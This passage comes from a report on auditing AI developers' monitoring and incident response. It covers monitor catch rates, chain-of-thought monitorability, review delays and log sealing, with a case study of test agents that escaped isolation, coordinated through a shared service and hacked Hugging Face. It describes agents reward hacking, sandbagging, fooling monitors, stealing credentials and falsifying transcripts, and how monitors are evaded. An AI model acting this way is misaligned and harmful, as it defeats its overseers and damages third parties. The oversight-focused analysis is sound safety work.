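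METR also found that the better monitors usually detected the unrelated activity but often didn't judge it suspicious enough to flag. The auditor should therefore read the monitor's explanation for each planted case it failed to flag. If the explanation describes the act correctly but dismisses it, changing the monitor's instructions might be enough. A monitor that didn't detect the act at all probably needs to be replaced with a stronger one.

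### From staged cases to real misconduct

Pistillo and colleagues think that planted tests plausibly overstate how well monitors detect real misconduct, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Auditors can also only stage the kinds of failure they think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began to use a model that could work on a task for a very long time, the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and then built new tests from those failures, which should help with the next model if it fails in similar ways.

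Misconduct is even harder to detect when an agent tries to conceal it. Anthropic's monitoring reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, but when the company gave a model repeated chances to get its hacks past the monitor, about 40% of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial, and it may be right about present models. METR's pilot review at Anthropic also found that simple attacks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the reviewer had warned the monitor about them. This is compatible with a catch rate above 80% on staged transcripts, because a monitor that recognises misconduct well can still be easy to deceive deliberately.

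A catch rate also goes out of date when the agents improve. METR's experiment found that more capable agents were better at completing the secret task unnoticed, and that more capable monitors were better at catching agents. A developer that tested its monitor on last year's agents and then gave staff a stronger model can't assume the old figure still holds. The auditor should produce at least some of the planted cases with the strongest agent in internal use, and repeat the test when a stronger one arrives.

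Planted cases can also understate how well monitors work. If the auditor writes difficult cases while real agents mostly misbehave in clumsy ways, as they did in METR's tests, the monitors may catch a larger share of real misconduct than of planted misconduct. A detection rate of 80% on planted cases is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate on real misconduct. The auditor can defend the finding that "monitors flagged 40 of 50 planted cases of these four kinds", but she would be guessing if she wrote that "monitors catch 80% of misconduct", because she has never seen the real agents misbehave.

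### Relying on written reasoning

Many monitors work much better when they can read an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitoring the reasoning, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. It found most of the leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". METR's 28-point difference for GPT-5 is consistent with this. The difference for Claude was only six points, but the monitors saw a summary of Claude's reasoning, and they caught Claude fairly often even without seeing any reasoning.

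The advantage lasts only as long as models write down the relevant reasoning. Charnock and colleagues give several reasons from 2026 to doubt that they will keep doing so. OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6, at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform on tests in ways that even specialised monitors missed. This doesn't show that Astra does so without being told to. But if the developer's monitoring works only because the model doesn't hide its reasoning, though it could, the auditor should say so in her report.

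Training can also make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting misconduct. If a developer rewards a model partly for what its reasoning looks like, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, regardless of what it then does. Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the content of a model's reasoning affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes. Nobody has shown how much harm this did, and outsiders know about the error only because the company found and disclosed it.

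An auditor can measure how much a developer's monitors depend on the agent's written reasoning by scoring each planted case twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the agent's actions and outputs. If the monitors flag 45 of 50 cases with the reasoning and 26 without it, the developer can fairly report a 90% detection rate for its present model, but it should plan for a rate closer to 52% in case the reasoning stops being informative. The auditor should repeat both scores for every new model and check the training records for rewards that depended on the reasoning, since such rewards could make the score with reasoning misleading before it starts to fall.

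## Testing how alerts are reviewed and incidents are handled

After a monitor flags a run, filters determine whether anyone sees the flag, and people decide how to respond. Outsiders have published very little about how well developers handle these steps. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its own human-review stage.

Conventional IT and security auditors can do much of this work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) class monitoring and incident response as system-level controls in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, and argue that these auditors' skills transfer well to them. An auditor may be unable to write a realistic test case for a monitor but can still establish that a serious flag went unopened for five days. She needs engineers mainly to judge whether reviewers reached the right conclusion.

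### Following flags forward

The auditor draws a random sample from everything the monitors flagged rather than from the reviewers' queue, because filters remove most flags before they reach the queue. She follows each sampled flag until someone closes it. To do this, she needs access to the escalation rules, the queues, the filters and the incident log.

The auditor first checks that every flag is accounted for. Suppose monitors raised 12,000 flags in a quarter. Filters dropped 11,000, staff closed 900, and 80 are still open. The auditor should find out what happened to the other 20 before she samples anything.

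The 11,000 dropped flags are hard to check by reading because nearly all of them will be duplicates and false alarms, so planted test cases work better. In the earlier example, monitors flagged 40 of 50 planted cases. If 36 of those 40 reach a reviewer, the filters keep an estimated 90% of flagged misconduct of that kind, although with so few cases the true share could be from about 77% to 96%.

Filters also change, and Anthropic doesn't always measure the effect. An auditor can ask for a dated list of the changes and run one week's flags through the old and new versions. People can then read the flags that only the old version kept. The auditor should also check how the filters merge duplicates, because a rule that combines all flags from one test could hide whether three agents misbehaved or three hundred.

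The auditor then looks at what the reviewer saw. Some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read, so reviewers of long runs have to rely on summaries written by AI models. Wijk and colleagues, who used AI models to analyse those transcripts, found one case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The AI-written summary of that run did not make clear that the act was malicious, and a busy reviewer who saw only the summary could easily have closed the case. For each sampled flag, the auditor should therefore compare the summary with the log and note anything important that the summary left out.

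### Measuring the delay

Auditors should measure response time from when the agent acts, not from when the flag reaches the review queue. Much monitoring happens after the event, so the harm may be complete before there is a flag to review. Auditors need the times of the action, the flag, the first human review, the decision and any resulting restriction.

Some developers may not have all these times. The transcripts that OpenAI gave to METR and Redwood Research showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing to reconstruct those times. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. An auditor who wants to measure delays should ask before she arrives whether the times she needs are available.

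Averages can hide the worst delays. If the developer that left 60 of its 600 serious flags waiting for five days in September handled the other 540 in two hours each, its median delay was two hours, the same as it would have been without the failure. An auditor who visits while the 60 are still open and counts only closed flags will find that staff handled 100% on time. She should count every flag raised in the period, open or closed, which gives 90% on time, and report the age of the oldest open flag.

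How quickly staff need to respond to an alert depends on what the agents can do in the meantime. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. By 14:43, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials from the company's own cybersecurity monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A response at the four-hour limit used in earlier examples would also have come too late to protect the secrets.

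Flags raised during training need a different time limit for review, because a model that is rewarded for misconduct may learn to repeat it. A reviewer has to see the flag in time to affect the training run. Even a review two days later could come after the model has learned the behaviour.

### From misconduct to timely review

The auditor can now combine her results for the whole chain. The figures below are illustrative and start with 1,000 runs that contain misconduct.

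| Stage | Share that passes | Bad runs left | Bad runs lost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the run | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 760 | 190 |
| The filters keep the flag | 90% | 684 | 76 |
| A person reviews it in time | 85% | 581 | 103 |

Although each share is fairly high, people review only about 58% of the misconduct in time. The calculation also shows where money would help. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would bring the total to 654, and raising timely review from 85% to 95% would bring it to 650. Building a much better monitor may be difficult, but a developer can probably find more reviewers for nights and weekends within a few months.

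Multiplying the shares is valid only if each one is measured on the bad runs left after the previous stage, but developers are more likely to have figures for all flags. Staff may well review 85% of all flags in time because most are obvious false alarms that take a minute to close. Real misconduct takes longer to understand, and if staff review only 70% of the real cases in time, the result falls from 58% to 48%.

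Small errors also add up. If every share in the table could be five percentage points higher or lower, the result could be as low as 46% or as high as 73%, though all four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. The auditor can check the product by planting cases and counting how many a person reviews in time. If 58 out of 100 are reviewed in time, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 67%. She has to start the cases in places chosen from her own list of where agents run, or she will miss the losses from poor coverage.

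### Why staff closed each case

The 58% includes every case that somebody looked at in time, even if the reviewer wrongly dismissed it. For each closed flag in her sample, the auditor therefore records who closed it, whether that person had the authority to restrict the agent, and what reason they gave. She then asks two experienced engineers to judge a sample of dismissed flags without seeing the original decision.

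Suppose staff dismissed 1,000 flags in a quarter and confirmed 20 as misconduct. The engineers re-examine 100 of the dismissed flags and conclude that four were misconduct. That suggests about 40 wrong dismissals in total, with a plausible range of 16 to 98, so staff probably dismissed more misconduct than they confirmed, even though a 4% error rate sounds low.

Some patterns in the records are worth investigating, but each could have an innocent explanation.

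| Pattern | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A growing backlog | Too few reviewers, or a monitor that raises too many false alarms | A new monitor caused a temporary rise | See whether serious flags are waiting, and whether the queue has begun to shrink |
| Hundreds of identical closing notes | Staff close flags in bulk without reading them | The team agreed on wording for a familiar false alarm | Open 20 of the flags and compare the time spent with the length of the logs |
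| Many flags closed just before the deadline | Staff close cases to meet the target | Staff leave less urgent flags until last | Have engineers re-examine these flags separately |
| An empty incident register | Nobody records incidents, or the bar for recording one is too high | Nothing serious happened | Look for incidents known from other sources |

An empty register is the hardest of these to interpret, because well-behaved agents and a careless safety team would both produce one. Planted cases help here too. If reviewers confirmed 31 of them as serious before they learned of the test, the register should have 31 entries. If it has none, staff don't record even the incidents they recognise.

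### Working back from incidents

Tracing flags to their outcomes cannot reveal misconduct that no monitor flagged, so the auditor should also start from known incidents and work back to the earliest sign that should have led someone to act. She needs incidents that came to light without the monitors, for example through an outage or a password that someone cancelled in a hurry. For each one, she looks for every earlier sign and finds out who saw it and what they did.

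An alert that preceded an incident looks like a much clearer warning once people know the outcome. An auditor can reduce this hindsight bias by mixing the alerts that came before the incident with others from the same week and asking engineers who don't know the outcome which ones they would have escalated.

The Hugging Face break-in shows what this kind of tracing can uncover. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model had solved 198 of them across many attempts. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation discovered they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a service they used to install software. About 1,200 of them used it this way, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private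 code repositories.

OpenAI's report makes it possible to follow the warnings and the response to each.

| Date (2026) | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed; OpenAI's report describes no further action at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and to the message board, and advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
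| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory the night before | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI's report describes no alert |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
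| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from end to end. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agent four days later, partly by chance. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation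 who say that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it, and OpenAI's own dates support their account.

Auditors can learn the most from the alert of 27 June. The tool worked, someone investigated the alert, and the diagnosis was right, so the calculation above would have counted this case among the 58% that people reviewed in time. But the test continued. On-call staff had identified the message board, yet more than a week later, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that it existed or why it mattered. Monitoring software could not have fixed this, because the problem was the lack of a rule about who had to be told and who could stop the test.

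Deciding whether to stop the test was harder at the time than it looks now. Because the test was meant to produce hacking, staff may have thought they were seeing a noisy version of normal behaviour. However, nobody had asked the agents to communicate with one another or to use Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, which may explain why the people who understood the alert didn't pass it to people who would have worried about it. An auditor can test for this problem by asking several teams who would be responsible for such an alert, since if their answers differ, probably nobody would take responsibility for it.

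The auditor should also measure the delay before discovery separately from the delay before notification. A developer could consistently notify others promptly, and meet any legal reporting deadline that runs from discovery, while taking far too long to notice what its agents have done. Agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in the attack. It then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. It had been similarly quick on 6 July, when it told the maker of Artifactory about a vulnerability one day after finding the damage.

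### What the outside investigators could see

Three people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries, which amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators also checked whether the records were complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could miss agents that used the board but didn't attack anyone. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agent had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts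 were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts were missing nearly 10% of what those agents did there. An auditor can use the same check on incident records that a developer has selected.

Some of the surviving records were also unreliable. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

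There was so much material that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI models. The $400,000 cost works out at roughly $300 per transcript, ignoring the work on the messages. The models made mistakes that took time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them to protect other agents, although they saw no sign of this. An auditor who needs AI help should use a model from another developer for at least part of the work and read a random sample of the transcripts herself.

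The investigation still yielded an explanation of the attack that OpenAI's own report did not give. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible and hoped to trick the scorer. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to do this, but removing impossible tasks might help a great deal.

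But the investigation can't show whether OpenAI handled the alerts well. Its agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, its response, its planned repairs and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, after the decisions of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI (2026) promised on 21 July to review the incident with external advisers, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee. The public account of how staff responded therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is fairly candid, since it includes the advice not to stop the test, but no independent investigator has published a check of it.

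According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevented anyone from testing whether the model would do the same thing again. A developer could keep one copy in a sealed environment and let investigators use it under supervision.

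For an audit of incident handling, the list would need to include the alerts, the on-call staff's messages and the record of each decision. These are much smaller than 1,300 very long transcripts, so the audit could cost far less than this investigation did.

### Checking the repairs

After an incident, the auditor looks for evidence that the developer carried out each corrective measure it promised. A closed ticket isn't enough, so she should also repeat the original problem in a harmless form and see whether the measure stops it.

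Even this can miss a deeper fault. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a shared password from new runs, blocked the weaknesses it had found in Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could send. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. An auditor who checked that afternoon would have found every measure in place and apparently working. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through it again. The repairs had closed the known routes, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and access to the same service. The auditor should therefore ask which cause each measure addresses, and check again a few weeks after the work resumes.

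OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules. When a monitor flags worrying behaviour, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff knew that the alert was real, so if it had been severe enough to page them, this rule would have required them to stop the test. Pausing unless staff can show that the alert is false is the right default, because agents can do serious damage in an afternoon.

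The auditor can test the rule by staging a severe but harmless case at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, in a run the company can do without, and timing the response. She should also look at alerts that staff declared false after about 25 minutes, because pausing a large experiment is expensive and unpopular, and staff can easily avoid it by calling the alert false.

Several of OpenAI's other measures were not yet in place when it published its report in August. It was developing a tool to halt tests across the company and rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, and it intended to clarify who can decide to pause work or isolate systems. An auditor should ask for a completion date for each measure and, once that date has passed, an example of the measure in use.

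### Interviewing reviewers

Records rarely explain why a reviewer hesitated, so the auditor should interview reviewers one at a time, without their managers, and ask about particular cases instead of the procedure. She might ask about the last serious flag they closed, how long they had to review it, and which kinds of alert the team has learned to ignore. If a reviewer reports handling 50 flags in an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than ten minutes for each, which the auditor can compare with the length of the logs.

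The most useful questions are about who has the authority to stop a run. An auditor looking into the 27 June alert would ask the on-call staff what they would have needed to see before stopping the test, whom they would have had to call first, and whether they expected to get in trouble if the alert proved harmless. She should ask their managers the same questions separately. If a manager says any reviewer can stop a run, but the reviewers say they would first ask the researcher who owns it, the reviewers are probably describing what would happen at night. She can then ask when a reviewer last stopped a run without asking anyone, and check the answer against the records.

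## Auditing without access to every system

An auditor needs access to logs, queues, live monitors and staff to test a monitoring chain fully, and few developers will give her all of it. From documents alone, she can judge little more than how a control is designed, which can be misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 data breach but left known weaknesses unpatched. A reviewer who had read only the policies might well have approved of them.

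### Documents and drafts

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report over about ten weeks, using drafts, internal documents, written answers and conversations with Anthropic staff (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

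METR began by sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about deception. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, though monitoring should have caught it if it happened. A checklist like this is better than an open question because a company that wants to mislead the reviewer has to make a specific false statement. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so any of them could have objected to a false one.

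The most useful result came from a follow-up question about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which monitors read. Anthropic had first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. So a reviewer can expose an honest mistake without seeing any live system. But Anthropic found this mistake itself, and a company that wanted to hide it could have repeated its first answer.

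METR had few ways to catch a deliberate lie. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, but by publication it had interviewed only one, whose account broadly matched the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, although those estimates mattered to its conclusion. It acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

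Anthropic gave METR some evidence of how it had checked its monitors' accuracy, but METR still thought the report might be overconfident about how reliable the monitoring was. METR recommended testing the monitors on incidents that people had identified. It also recommended recording incidents more thoroughly, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Developers can't use that argument for much stronger models, so they will need better evidence about their monitoring.

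### Models and information from four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report* covering February and March 2026, METR got more access, and from four companies instead of one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR could therefore measure for itself what the agents were able to do. To judge whether the companies' monitoring would stop them, it relied largely on what the companies told it, along with public documents and one red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. The conclusion about robustness depends partly on how good the monitoring is, so it would be less certain if a company had described its monitoring too favourably.

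When an auditor asks several companies for the same information, an unusually vague answer stands out. Readers of the public report got little of this benefit, because METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Participants could also withdraw without public notice before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether any did. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and that its need for good working relationships influenced such decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but the report is better evidence about the industry as a whole than about any one company's monitoring.

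### Working on site with company devices

METR learned far more about Anthropic's monitoring from its three-week pilot inside the company, where a METR employee could examine the systems directly, than from the document review it had published about five months earlier. The two projects had different aims, though, and the monitoring had probably changed in between.

An auditor on site usually works on a laptop that the developer manages, which protects the developer's secrets but also lets it see what she searches for and decide what her account can open. If her account doesn't show a folder, she may not know it exists. A simple check is to sit next to an employee who does similar work and compare what each of them can open.

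Working on site also doesn't guarantee a broad investigation. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but they had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand, as Goyal, Cen and Ho recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). International nuclear inspectors are similarly restricted. According to Charnock and colleagues, they can visit only agreed "strategic points" in the facilities that a state has declared, and the state's representatives may accompany them. That works if the points are well chosen. For monitoring, they should include where logs enter the system, the filters and the reviewers' queue.

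### Samples and tests that the developer handles

If an auditor can't search the logs herself, she can choose runs from a list and have the developer fetch them. Even if she chooses at random, the developer has time to edit an embarrassing transcript, replace it or report it missing. She can make this harder by setting a short deadline, watching an employee retrieve the files and counting every missing file as a failure. She still can't request a run that isn't on the list.

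The auditor can send the developer 50 test transcripts and ask it to run its monitor on them. A dishonest developer could use a stronger monitor than the one in daily use, lower the flagging threshold for the day, or have somebody read the transcripts first.

Goyal and colleagues simulated a related kind of cheating, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with its model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. They trained small neural networks to spot these substitutions. A network given only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it could use. When it was also given the raw score behind each answer and the values inside the model, it ranked a substituted response as more suspicious than an honest one about 69% of the time on average. The models were tiny, with only five inputs each, so this figure is weak evidence about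 real monitors. Still, an auditor who receives only "flagged" or "not flagged" has almost nothing with which to check the developer's honesty.

The auditor should ask for the monitor's score and written explanation for every case. She can also send the developer a few cases twice under different names, and include some that she has already planted in the live system. If the live monitor missed a case last month and the developer reports that it caught the same case today, she can ask what changed.

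Tests like these can also fail when the developer is honest. In 2025, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with MALT, METR's own set of labelled transcripts. It dropped the plan after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviour in MALT differed too much from what the monitors were meant to detect. The decision was reasonable, but it left METR relying on Anthropic's evidence about the monitors' accuracy.

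### Read-only rooms

In American patent cases, one side's experts often have to read the other side's source code on a secured computer at a law firm. They can't take copies away, and the firm logs every inspection. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean rooms" to share information that would help a competitor if the deal fell through. Gomez and colleagues suggest a version for AI developers, with no outside network, no copying and a record of everything the auditor does.

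A read-only room works well for a monitor's instructions, which may fill a few pages, but badly for transcripts, because a single one can take weeks to read. If the auditor can't search them or run her own software, she can check only a tiny part of them. The developer also decides what to load onto the room's computer, and could learn what the auditor suspects from the record of what she opens.

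These problems have partial remedies. The developer can install the auditor's search software in the room after checking it. It can also have someone outside the monitoring team keep the record of her activity and show it to the team only if there is evidence of a leak. She should also be able to ask for more files during her visit, so that she can follow up on anything unexpected the same day.

### Sealed logs

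A developer can make later changes to a log detectable without showing anyone its contents. A program computes a short string of characters from the log, called a hash or cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if even one letter of the log changes. On the day it creates the log, the developer gives the fingerprint to an outside organisation. Months later, the auditor computes the fingerprint again, and if the two match, she knows that nobody has altered the log since that day.

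A developer can hand over one fingerprint for a whole day instead of millions. Software can combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one is left. Web browsers rely on a similar system to detect improperly issued website certificates.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence about AI agents by who could falsify it without anyone noticing.

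| Evidence | Falsification that an auditor could detect | Falsification that she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | None | Any |
| Logs that the developer or its supplier controls | Changes by the agent | Changes by the developer or supplier |
| Logs whose fingerprints an outsider holds | Later changes by anyone | False records that the supplier made before sealing them |
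| Records from a protected computing environment, also sealed | Invention of records before sealing | Attacks on the protected hardware itself |

Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade the evidence for an opinion by the weakest record the opinion depends on. For example, if a conclusion about review times needs both sealed timestamps and an ordinary spreadsheet of staff shifts, the evidence gets the spreadsheet's lower grade.

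A developer that seals its logs once a quarter has up to three months in which to change them. Sealing them every minute leaves much less opportunity, but it doesn't detect entries that were already false. If someone had sealed the transcripts that agents falsified during the Hugging Face break-in immediately after the falsification, the false transcripts would have matched their fingerprints.

A sealed log can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an organisation that took fingerprints of the content at 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 addresses because its software might not have read all the content. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its upper limit. The fingerprints were correct but might have covered only the beginning of each file. A similar limit in a developer's logging could cut off the end of the longest runs, and the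 auditor would find no sign of tampering.

Each important record should come with a statement of whether the recording finished, which runs or files it came from, and what the developer excluded and why. The auditor still has to check that statement against other evidence.

### Queries that release only an answer

An auditor may need only a number from a log that she isn't allowed to read. She and the developer can agree on a program that counts, for instance, how many serious flags waited more than four hours. The program runs in a protected environment, reads the full log and releases only the count. The hardware also signs a statement of which program it ran, a process called attestation, so the developer can't secretly substitute one that always reports zero.

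Even a correct program will give the auditor a false result if the log is inaccurate, for example because the developer left out a thousand flags. She should therefore have the program also take the fingerprint of its input, so that she can compare it with the one held outside the company. A mistake in the program could also produce a wrong answer, so she should first test it on a small invented log for which she knows the correct answer.

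The developer, by contrast, worries that a series of individually harmless answers can reveal a secret. Suppose the auditor asks how many agents used an unreleased tool, then asks again with one team's runs excluded. She can subtract to learn how much that team uses the tool. The developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries or refusing to report on small groups, but either restriction makes it harder for her to investigate anything surprising. Fixed queries work much better for checking claims about coverage and delay than for finding unknown kinds of misconduct.

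The program could also be an AI model that reads transcripts and reports only how many contain misconduct. But a model related to the developer's monitor may miss the same misconduct. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose errors overlapped so much that together they were only about as informative as two independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors.

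Suppose a monitor and an auditor's model each miss 10% of bad runs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same run 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.44, both miss it about 5% of the time (0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09). That correlation comes from a study of judges of written answers, not monitors, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that using another company's model would reduce the overlap without removing it.

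### Relying on internal audit

If a company has an internal audit department, its staff report to the board and already work within the company's security rules, so they may be able to read material that outsiders can't. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping the head of internal audit in charge and having them bring in outside specialists. The company could then restrict its most sensitive records to its own auditors, while the outsiders work from checked answers and summaries. METR did something similar in 2025, when it read an unredacted draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, an internal group that had examined the same sabotage report.

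Internal auditors work for the company, which is an obvious weakness. Some may have helped design the monitors they now check, since few people have the necessary skills. The outside auditor should ask who can dismiss the head of internal audit and where the team's members worked before. She should also repeat some of the team's tests. If she repeats 20 of 200 and gets a different result in four, she shouldn't rely on the rest.

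Ghanem and Al-Bander used a mathematical model to compare ways of auditing an AI agent for four kinds of fault that the agent had missed. An internal team using ordinary logs and an AI model from the same family as the agent would find and report about 6% of two kinds of fault and none of the other two. The same team would report 52% to 60% of each kind if it had well-protected records and independent tools, including another vendor's model. An outside firm using a model from the agent's family would report about 9% of three of the four kinds, even with sealed logs.

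These figures are based on assumptions, not observations of real audits. For example, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an internal team would report 60% of the faults it found, but nobody knows whether that rate would hold the week before a major launch. Still, the comparison suggests that hiring an outside auditor won't help much if she uses the developer's own model to look for faults that the model tends to miss.

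Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got no points for involving an internal audit team, so many developers may currently have none to rely on.

### Comparing independent records

Falsifying two records is harder than falsifying one, especially if different organisations keep them. An auditor who can't read the reviewers' messages might compare the incident register with the records of the outside company that sends alerts to the reviewers' phones. If an alert went out at 2 a.m. and the register has no entry for it, she can ask why. After an attack on another company, she can compare the developer's account with the victim's logs.

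An auditor can also compare people's accounts, as METR tried to do when it asked to interview employees who hadn't read Anthropic's checklist answers. Anthropic found candidates through an open call for volunteers, who may be unusually content or worried. METR could also approach other employees privately, so it did not have to rely on volunteers alone.

As with lists of runs, records that look independent may share a source. If the incident register and the review queue both take their times from a server whose clock is wrong, their times will match but be wrong. If the records disagree, the auditor knows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

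### Checking review times with 60 transcripts

Suppose a developer claims that last quarter its staff reviewed at least 90% of serious flags within four hours of the agent's action. It won't show the auditor its raw transcripts, because they contain unreleased code. But its software sealed every transcript and timestamp within a minute of recording it, and an outside firm holds the fingerprints. The developer will also show the auditor 60 transcripts with the secret passages blacked out.

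1. The developer gives the auditor a table of all 600 serious flags. Each row contains the times of the action, the flag and the first human review, but nothing from the transcript.
2. She computes the table's fingerprints and compares them with the outside firm's. They match, so nobody has changed a time since the software sealed it.
3. She works out the delays. According to the table, staff reviewed 582 of the 600 flags in time, or 97%. She has every row, so there is no sampling error, but a reviewer could have clicked "reviewed" without reading anything.
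4. She chooses 60 of those 582 flags at random. Both sides have agreed on a formula that uses the next national lottery draw, so neither can influence the choice.
5. An employee opens the 60 transcripts in a supervised room. The software sealed each line separately, so she can check the lines she sees against their fingerprints. She also gets the fingerprints of the hidden lines, which let her confirm that nobody has added or removed any. If the developer can't produce a transcript, she counts that flag as late.
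6. For each flag, she checks that the action happened at the recorded time and that the reviewer's notes mention something only a reader of the transcript would know.

When lines are sealed separately, the software should add some random characters to each short line before sealing it. Otherwise the auditor could guess what a hidden line contains, compute the fingerprint of her guess and see whether it matches.

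All 60 flags pass. If 27 or more of the 582 had really been late, she would have had less than a 5% chance of drawing 60 that were on time. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that staff reviewed at least 556 of the 600 flags (92.7%) in time, so the claim of 90% holds. If the developer had claimed 95%, she would have needed to see about 120 transcripts.

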